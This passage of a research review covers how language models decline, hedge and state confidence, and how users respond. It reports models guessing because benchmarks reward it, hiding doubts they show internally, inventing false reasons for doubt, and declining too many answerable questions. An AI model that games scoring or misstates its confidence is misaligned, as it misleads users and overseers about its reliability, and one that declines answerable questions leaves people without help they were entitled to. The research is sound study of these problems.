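To set the threshold for dropping claims, developers can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labeled examples to limit the error rate. Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) applied it to declining whole answers in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) applied it to removing individual claims from longer answers.

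Suppose the developers have 99 drafts in which people have marked every claim true or false and the model has given every claim a confidence score. For each draft, they write down the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there are none. Removing every claim with that score or lower would remove all the draft's false claims. They then sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. When the assistant writes a new draft, it deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

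If the new draft comes from the same source as the other 99, the highest score among its false claims is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. When it is, the assistant deletes every false claim, so at least 90% of new drafts should contain none after the deletions.

This holds whatever the model's confidence scores are like, but it assumes that the new drafts resemble the marked ones. It can fail if users start asking about more obscure subjects, or if the developers change the model without marking new drafts. It also relies on people having marked the claims correctly. And the 90% is an average, so the rate could be 99% on familiar topics and 60% on obscure ones.

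The guarantee does not limit how much the assistant deletes, so even an empty draft satisfies it. If the scores separate true claims from false ones poorly, the threshold will be high and the assistant will delete most of the true claims too. The guarantee also does not cover omissions, because a missing claim has no score.

### Questions that have no answer

Some tests of abstention use questions that nobody could answer as asked. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if the model expressed doubt, added a caveat or pointed out what was missing.

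Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining when they should. Within the Llama family, growing from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) made almost no difference. Training models to reason before answering made them worse at it. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science. Their reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not decline it.

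Giving models a standing instruction that described when to decline made them decline more often, without declining many more questions unnecessarily. This is encouraging for developers because it requires no retraining, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are of limited use now. The model judging the responses agreed with people only 88% of the time. The larger problem for judging over-trust is that an unanswerable question differs from one whose answer the model hasn't learned, a distinction that *I-CALM* (2026) makes. The dog question lacks a fact that anyone would need to answer it, while a request for a citation usually has a right answer that the model may or may not have learned. A model might detect that the weight is missing and still invent the citation.

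### Declining too often

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested models on short factual questions that had answers. They wrote the questions from Wikipedia, which they assumed was in every model's training data, so they counted every declined question as a mistake. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate of the tested models when it answered, but it declined more than half of the questions.

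| Model | Declined | Wrong when it answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.01% | 50.19% | 39.84% | 40.1% |

Which model is better depends on *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the 70B model scores higher because it gets more questions right. The 405B model scores higher once *c* is above about 0.29. With *c* at 1, it scores 20 points per 100 questions, while the 70B model scores about zero. With *c* at 3, both score below zero, so an assistant that declined every question would do better than either.

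The 56.77% probably overstates how many right answers the cautious model withheld. A fact can be in the training data without the model having learned it, and the model was right to decline when it would have answered wrongly. The test doesn't record what the model would have said, so 56.77% is an upper limit on the right answers it withheld.

### The wording of the option to decline

A model's willingness to decline can depend on what the option is called. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions from three medical collections, replacing the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". All the other options were wrong, so a careful model would always choose the replacement.

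GPT-5.2 was tested on difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, each with three wrong answers and one phrase as a fourth option. It chose the phrase about half the time when it was "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance". Random guessing would pick the phrase 25% of the time. On average, the other models preferred the phrases in the same order.

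Guo and colleagues treat the three phrases as equivalent, but "None of the Above" means that the other options are wrong. A model that had ruled out all three diagnoses would be right to choose it, and "I don't know" might describe its position poorly. That could explain part of the difference, but the model still erred by choosing a wrong diagnosis three-quarters of the time when "I don't know" was available.

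When the researchers offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. They warn that just adding this option can lead to more wrong answers. When GPT-5.2 answered without written reasoning, adding the option raised wrong answers by 3 percentage points on the *JAMA* cases but lowered them by 2 points on questions from an American medical exam, so the effect on this model was small and inconsistent.

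They also found that the gap between accuracy and willingness to decline tended to grow with model size. This can happen even if larger models decline as often as smaller ones, because they answer more questions correctly. The exam format may also encourage guessing, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to an assistant drafting a letter. Still, developers who give an assistant a set way to decline should evidently test more than one wording.

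### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets *c* to zero, so guessing is always the best strategy. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while declining earns nothing. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a major reason why models still hallucinate.

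A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers choose their training data and methods partly by these scores, so they may favor models that guess even if they want fewer hallucinations. The 2026 version of the argument includes results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors.

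Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for how hallucinations start. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, where some facts appear only once and can't be worked out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if everything in the collection is true. This explains invented references less well, because publications usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may be worse than databases at storing references.

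They propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the threshold rule solved for *c*. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want to add these instructions to the well-known benchmarks because specialized hallucination tests have less influence on developers.

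### The proposal tested on four models

In the 2026 paper, four models answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. In a repeat of the test, each model checked itself by answering every question twice and declining if its two answers disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
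|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When *c* is 1, all four models score higher with the check than without it.

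The ranking of the models changes too. Without the check, GPT-5 was 12 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 gave fewer wrong answers and scores slightly higher when *c* is 1.

When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the models declined more often as it rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. Even when the penalty is stated, a model still has to identify which answers are doubtful.

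When the penalties were stated, the check improved every model's score, even when the penalty was zero. But in the zero-penalty case the instructions told the model never to decline, so the researchers had the check pick the better of the two answers. The small gains in accuracy there came from this different procedure and don't show that declining has no downside.

### Replies to the argument

Benchmarks are probably not the only thing that rewards guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reward models, which guide a language model's training by predicting how people would rate its answers. Reward models therefore learn the preference for confident answers described earlier. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues found that participants were less satisfied with declined answers than with hallucinations, even though they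 rated the hallucinations less accurate than true answers. A company that fixed its benchmarks would still have a commercial reason to let its assistant guess.

Another reply is that no change in scoring could eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both the argument about scoring and a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the proof defines a hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, which would presumably include "I don't know".

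It is also hard to show that benchmarks cause the guessing. Guessing mathematically raises a model's score, but this does not prove that developers' attention to scores produced the behaviour of today's assistants. The best evidence in these studies concerns training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of its training. The model declined to answer less often after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This supports the idea that right-or-wrong rewards discourage declining. But developers control those rewards and could add a penalty for errors without waiting for benchmark reform.

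Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask for something. A model could learn to decline appropriately in tests that announce a penalty for wrong answers, but still guess when a writer asks for a paragraph with references. *I-CALM* explores putting the values of right, wrong and declined answers into the prompt of an assistant already in use. Users then don't have to supply these values, but someone still has to choose the penalty.

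### What developers ask of an unsure model

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues. They call this ranking vague, although three of the four did the work at OpenAI. Under the threshold rule, the ranking requires only that *c* be greater than zero, so an assistant that declines below 5% confidence and one that declines below 95% would both satisfy it.

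Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This standard covers calibration but sets no threshold for declining to answer. Claude could meet it by giving a doubtful citation with a clear warning or by leaving the citation out.

### How often recent models decline

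AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. For 2026 models, the website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are easy to misread as the share of all answers that were wrong.

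GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. It answered 86% of the remaining 43% incorrectly, or about 37% of all questions, and declined or partly answered about 6%. Roughly 39% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong, which is a high error rate but less than half of what the 86% headline figure might suggest.

These figures are second-hand, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The test also uses difficult questions, so users should expect fewer errors in routine drafting. Still, the models differed greatly when they didn't have the right answer. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided giving a wrong answer in about 64% of those cases, and GPT-5.5 in about 14%.

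## Hedging phrases and confidence scores

An assistant that answers despite some doubt can add a hedging phrase, such as "I'm not sure, but", or a confidence score, such as "80% confident". Either can change from one answer to the next, unlike a standing disclaimer. But both apply to the whole answer, so they don't show which part may be wrong, whereas highlighting doubtful words does.

### Hedges on medical answers

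In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedging phrases with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer from memory, and participants could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers with links to sources from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The text of the answers came from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

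One of the AI groups saw answers without hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The estimates below adjust for differences between participants and questions.

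| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Said they searched the internet | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |
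| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 2.10 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges lowered confidence in the AI's answers, reduced agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges changed all three measures in the same directions, but by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on any of these measures, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters.

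The hedged groups didn't differ significantly from the plain-answer group in how long they took or in their use of other sources. Participants seem to have read the sources less than they reported. They said they used the linked pages on 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

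The people without AI were the fastest. They also got the most questions right, partly because the AI was wrong half the time. When it was right, people who saw plain answers got 88.5% of the questions correct, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. When it was wrong, they got 33.0% correct, compared with 64.7%. The groups that saw hedged answers did no worse than the plain-answer group when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did better than the plain-answer group but still much worse than people without AI.

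### Why a random hedge can help

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each hedged group. Each question had only two options, so when the AI was wrong, any participant who also got the question wrong had given the AI's answer. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the AI's.

| | Right, no hedge | Right, hedged | Wrong, no hedge | Wrong, hedged |
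|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

In both groups, the hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. Because the hedges were random, participants couldn't have used them to identify the wrong answers, and probably did so by checking. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, they spent 2.23 minutes on questions with hedged answers and 1.84 minutes on the others.

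On this account, a hedge prompts people to check the answer, and checking shows them whether it is right. A hedge on a citation can help a writer in the same way, because citations are easy to look up. A hedge on a claim the writer can't check would help much less.

First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, the first-person-hedge group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the plain-answer group. These two figures come from separate exploratory analyses, so the difference is only suggestive.

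Participants in both hedged groups were also slightly less confident in their own final answers when the AI had hedged. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) likewise found that uncertainty messages about a whole answer made people less confident in their final decisions.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

When an assistant doesn't state its confidence, readers have to infer it from the explanation, and they don't do this well. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared 301 people's judgments with the internal confidence of three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers calculated this confidence from token probabilities. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

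With ordinary explanations, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, while the models' own confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

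In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations used the phrase "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The short ones contained only that phrase and the answer, with a median of nine words, while the long ones had medians of 64 to 115 words. People were more confident in answers with surer wording. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with short ones.

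An assistant may hedge in its first sentence and then write several paragraphs of explanation. The extra text could restore much of the users' confidence that the hedge removed, without giving them any more reason to believe the answer.

### Matching the phrase to the signal

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording depended on the model's confidence. Under their rule, the assistant would say it wasn't sure when confidence was below a lower threshold, that it was sure when confidence was above a higher one, and that it was somewhat sure in between. They already had people's ratings of answers with each kind of wording, so they kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the rule.

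In the remaining ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, so nobody used an assistant that followed the rule. Someone who did might learn over time that its phrases were informative and pay more attention to them.

The matched wording helped people judge the model's answers but didn't improve their own. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which may be why hedging improved their accuracy.

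The case for matching the phrase to the signal, instead of hedging everywhere, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a hedge makes people follow wrong answers *g* percentage points less often and right answers *l* points less often. If *q* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, hedging leads to more correct decisions only when

*q* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and with right answers by 3.0, so they improve people's accuracy only if more than 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement by 15.2 and 11.7 points, which raises the threshold to 43%. Half of the hedged answers in the experiment were wrong, which is above both thresholds. But if an assistant is right 90% of the time and hedges every answer, only 10% of its hedged answers are wrong. If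 people reacted as they did in the experiment, impersonal hedges would then lower their accuracy by about 9 points and first-person hedges by about 2.

These figures are rough, and people's reactions would probably change over time. A user who sees "I'm not sure" on every answer is likely to stop noticing it. The hedge would then do little harm, but the user would also get no useful warning about the one answer in ten that was wrong.

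*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how accurately an assistant has to place its hedges. In one condition, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge all 36 of an AI collaborator's incorrect turns and none of its correct ones. People's acceptance of the incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed (79% and 74%).

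In another condition, the AI hedged 42 turns based on its own uncertainty, of which 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance, and acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%. By the formula above, about 70% of the hedged turns would have to be wrong for the hedges to help, and 69% were, so the hedges led people to reject about as many right turns as wrong ones. Acceptance of the errors that the AI didn't hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, possibly because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

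The formula treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally harmful. In a court filing, accepting a wrong citation is much worse than rejecting a right one, so hedging would be worthwhile even if fewer of the hedged citations were wrong.

When models choose their own hedging words, those words don't reliably match their internal confidence, as the earlier comparison showed. The user's tone can also affect what a model says about uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A fixed rule like the one Steyvers and colleagues used avoids this, because the developer decides which phrase goes with each level of confidence.

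However, a model told to sound unsure can invent a false reason for doubt. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' examples, two carts collide and stick together, and the model correctly answers that they have the same velocity. When told to express low confidence, it adds that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. It would be safer for the model to express doubt without making up a reason.

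### What "80% confident" means to users

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for confidence indicators. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

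Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score could reduce over-reliance in one user and increase it in another. One user might read "80% confident" as a one-in-five chance of error and see a reason to check the answer, while another might think the answer has already been verified and see no need to.

The difference is especially large for drafts. In the earlier example, a draft with 20 claims, each 97% likely to be right, had a 54% chance of containing no errors. An assistant could accurately label this draft "54% confident", referring to the whole draft, or "97% confident", referring to the average claim. Many writers would throw the draft away if they saw the first label and send it without reading it closely if they saw the second.

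People also interpret hedging phrases in different ways. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI hedged, most said it could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. But a few thought it hedged to avoid liability or to seem more human. A person who believes this has little reason to treat a hedged answer differently from a confident one.

Most of the eight young people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact. Many also wanted sources and an explanation of where the number came from. The sample is too small to establish how common each interpretation is, but the interviews show that the meaning of a score isn't obvious. An assistant could at least say what the number refers to, for instance "about 1 in 5 answers like this one are wrong".

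### First impressions of confidence and source labels

Warren and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Some 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. About 95% said they checked AI answers some of the time. They mostly did this by searching online or looking at the AI's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

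The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about the care of a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. Some people saw the answer without an indicator. Others saw it with a confidence label, a more prominent label in a bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

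Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. The average accuracy rating was 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence answers. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The chatbot's expressed confidence therefore affected accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither affected them much. Even the wrong answers, which included advice to water a snake plant every day, averaged above the middle of the scale.

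The kind of indicator made little difference. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly higher initial trust than percentages, though most interviewees had preferred percentages. Ratings with an indicator were often no different from those without one. The researchers suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical answers, but the effect of high or low confidence on accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between topics.

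After participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't. The kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect. Uncertainty messages can still be useful, though, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, and outside experiments, people often never find out.

Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones, counting right and wrong answers together. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error more harshly because the indicator had led them to expect a correct answer. But high confidence had also raised people's initial ratings, so some of the larger fall may be the loss of that increase.

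The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot. Participants didn't have to act on the answer and had little reason to study the indicator, so the small effects can't show how much the same labels would change what people do with an answer they need.

### Scores that are too high or too low

The main objection to showing confidence scores is that they may mislead users. A high score could lead users to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have doubted, and a low score could lead them to discard a right one.

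Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

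When the average score matched the AI's accuracy, the advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. When the scores were too high, it raised accuracy by only 7.2 points, and the rate of following wrong advice was 13 points higher. When they were too low, it raised accuracy by 6.5 points, and the rate of rejecting right advice was 10 points higher. Both halves of the objection hold in this experiment. An average error of ten points in the scores removed about 40% of the benefit.

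Errors of this size are realistic. In the chart-reading test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 13.5 points above its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was about 8 points below.

A confidence score can also be accurate on average and still be high for wrong answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with AI advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles, the AI expressed high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven, it did the reverse, and on the other five it expressed medium confidence.

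Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 on those with reversed labels. People who had been right at first were more likely to switch to a wrong answer if it came with high confidence. Low confidence had an even larger effect on right advice, leading many people to keep a wrong answer. For people who had started with a wrong answer, Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds-based ratio of rejecting the right advice to accepting it, where 1 means that the two were equally common. The ratio was 0.53 when the advice had high confidence and 5.96 when it had low confidence.

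The labels always went with the same puzzles, so some of the difference may be due to the puzzles. The reversed labels are also an extreme case, because a real confidence signal would usually be at least slightly better than chance. Fregosi and colleagues describe the matching labels as calibrated, but they mostly varied discrimination, which developers can't improve much by rescaling the scores.

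Neither experiment included people who saw the advice without any confidence message. The results show that misleading scores are worse than accurate ones, but not that they are worse than no score. A developer deciding whether to show a mediocre confidence signal needs to know how it compares with showing none.

### Trust ratings and errors

Researchers often evaluate uncertainty messages by asking people how much they trust the assistant, but these ratings can stay the same while the number of errors changes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the AI's scores, its predictions or its overall ability, even though misleading scores lowered participants' accuracy by about five points. Only 26% of those who saw inflated scores recognized that the AI was overconfident, and 29% of those who saw deflated scores recognized that it was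 underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right.

Usefulness ratings can also be misleading. Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 out of 4 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. They rated advice at 2.21 when the confidence labels matched its correctness and at 2.09 when the labels were reversed. Matching the labels to correctness had a large effect on accuracy, but people's ratings depended much more on how confident the advice sounded.

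In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people's answers more accurate but lowered their desire to use the system from 3.25 with plain answers to 2.91, on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges scored 3.36, not significantly different from plain answers. People who saw first-person hedges more often attributed them to the AI's limitations (21% compared with 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed them to conflicting information or a hard question. Beliefs about the system's ability and integrity were much the same in all three groups. A company that chose its wording by how much people wanted to use the product would probably reject first-person hedges, even though they improved accuracy the most.

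Lower trust doesn't guarantee fewer errors either. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those shown misleading confidence scores now recognized that the scores were misleading. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often than in the first experiment, but they rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

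Participants' trust in the AI's predictions fell along with their trust in its inflated confidence scores. They could have allowed for the inflation and kept using the advice, which was still right 70% of the time.

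## Disclaimers and highlights inside a text

A writing assistant can also express doubt inside the text it produces. A disclaimer appears unchanged with every answer, while highlights mark particular words, claims or reasoning steps. When researchers compared the two, the disclaimer did at least as well as the highlights, although highlights ought to be more useful to a writer.

### A disclaimer compared with highlights

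In the two-stage experiment described earlier, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people two LSAT logic questions and two photographs of jars of beans, with advice from GPT-4o. A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it because the assistant might not know their full situation. A third group saw the advice with words highlighted in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A fourth group got an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so they had to work out which option the advice supported or do the last step of the calculation themselves.

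The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as right if it was closer to the true number than the participant's first estimate, and participants count as following it if they moved more than halfway towards it.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
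| Logic: wrong advice rejected | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Logic: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars: right advice followed | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: wrong advice rejected | 39% | 47% | 42% | 55% |
| Jars: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, people with plain advice followed 56% of the wrong advice. The rate fell to 44% with the disclaimer, 38% with highlights and 37% with the implicit answer. But people with highlights also followed less of the right advice, so the gap between the two rates grew only from 10 to 14 percentage points. Most of the fall in over-reliance came from people following the model less often, whether it was right or wrong.

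The disclaimer was the exception, because people who saw it followed slightly more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which widened the gap between the two to 27 points. It was the only intervention that significantly raised the appropriate reliance ratio, and it did so only on the logic questions.

The evidence for this exception is weak. The p-value was .04, and the researchers tested three interventions on two tasks. Even if none of them worked, six independent tests would have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. The tests also appear to be one-sided, because a comparison between two identical rates has a p-value of .5. A two-sided test would give about .08 for the disclaimer. The implicit answer's ratio of 1.54 was nearly as high but was not statistically significant. The data are therefore consistent with all three interventions helping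 a little on these two questions, and also with none of them helping.

### Why less over-reliance did not mean more correct answers

Across all four groups, participants answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly before the advice and 46.1% afterwards. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62.1%, so they gained 10 of the 26 percentage points available. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though over-reliance did.

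The questions were hard, which helps explain this. Participants' first answers were wrong 64% of the time, so someone who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own.

The results with the jars were no better. Participants' estimates were off by an average of 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% afterwards. Always choosing the better of the two numbers would have cut the error to 29.0%. The implicit answer probably discouraged some people from using the advice at all. Only 67% of those who got good advice in this form moved towards it even slightly, compared with 91% of those who saw it plainly.

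Like the random hedges described earlier, a disclaimer could help people tell right advice from wrong only by making them think harder or check. Participants in this experiment weren't supposed to use outside sources, but they could still check the advice by rereading the LSAT passage, which contains everything needed to test an argument. A photograph of a jar gives people much less to check against, which may be why the disclaimer didn't have the same effect on that task. Most claims in a draft are also hard to check unless the writer looks them up elsewhere.

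Bo and colleagues also compared the time participants spent on the advice with the time they had spent on the question alone. The disclaimer increased this relative time only a little, the highlights increased it significantly on both tasks, and the implicit answer nearly doubled it on the jars task. Highlights also lowered participants' ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was, but left them little better at judging it. On the logic questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after following wrong advice or rejecting right advice than after making the correct choice.

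### Improbable words and words that need editing

Part of the problem may be that the highlights marked improbable words, which are often correct, like "threadbare" in the earlier example. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested an alternative with 30 programmers who were correcting code written by OpenAI's Codex. That model dates from 2022 and is now outdated, but the comparison between two kinds of highlight is still relevant.

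Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks. In one task the code had no highlights, in another it had highlights on improbable tokens, and in the third on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find these likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to fix the same code beforehand, and marked any token that at least four out of six had changed. They set the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

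| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

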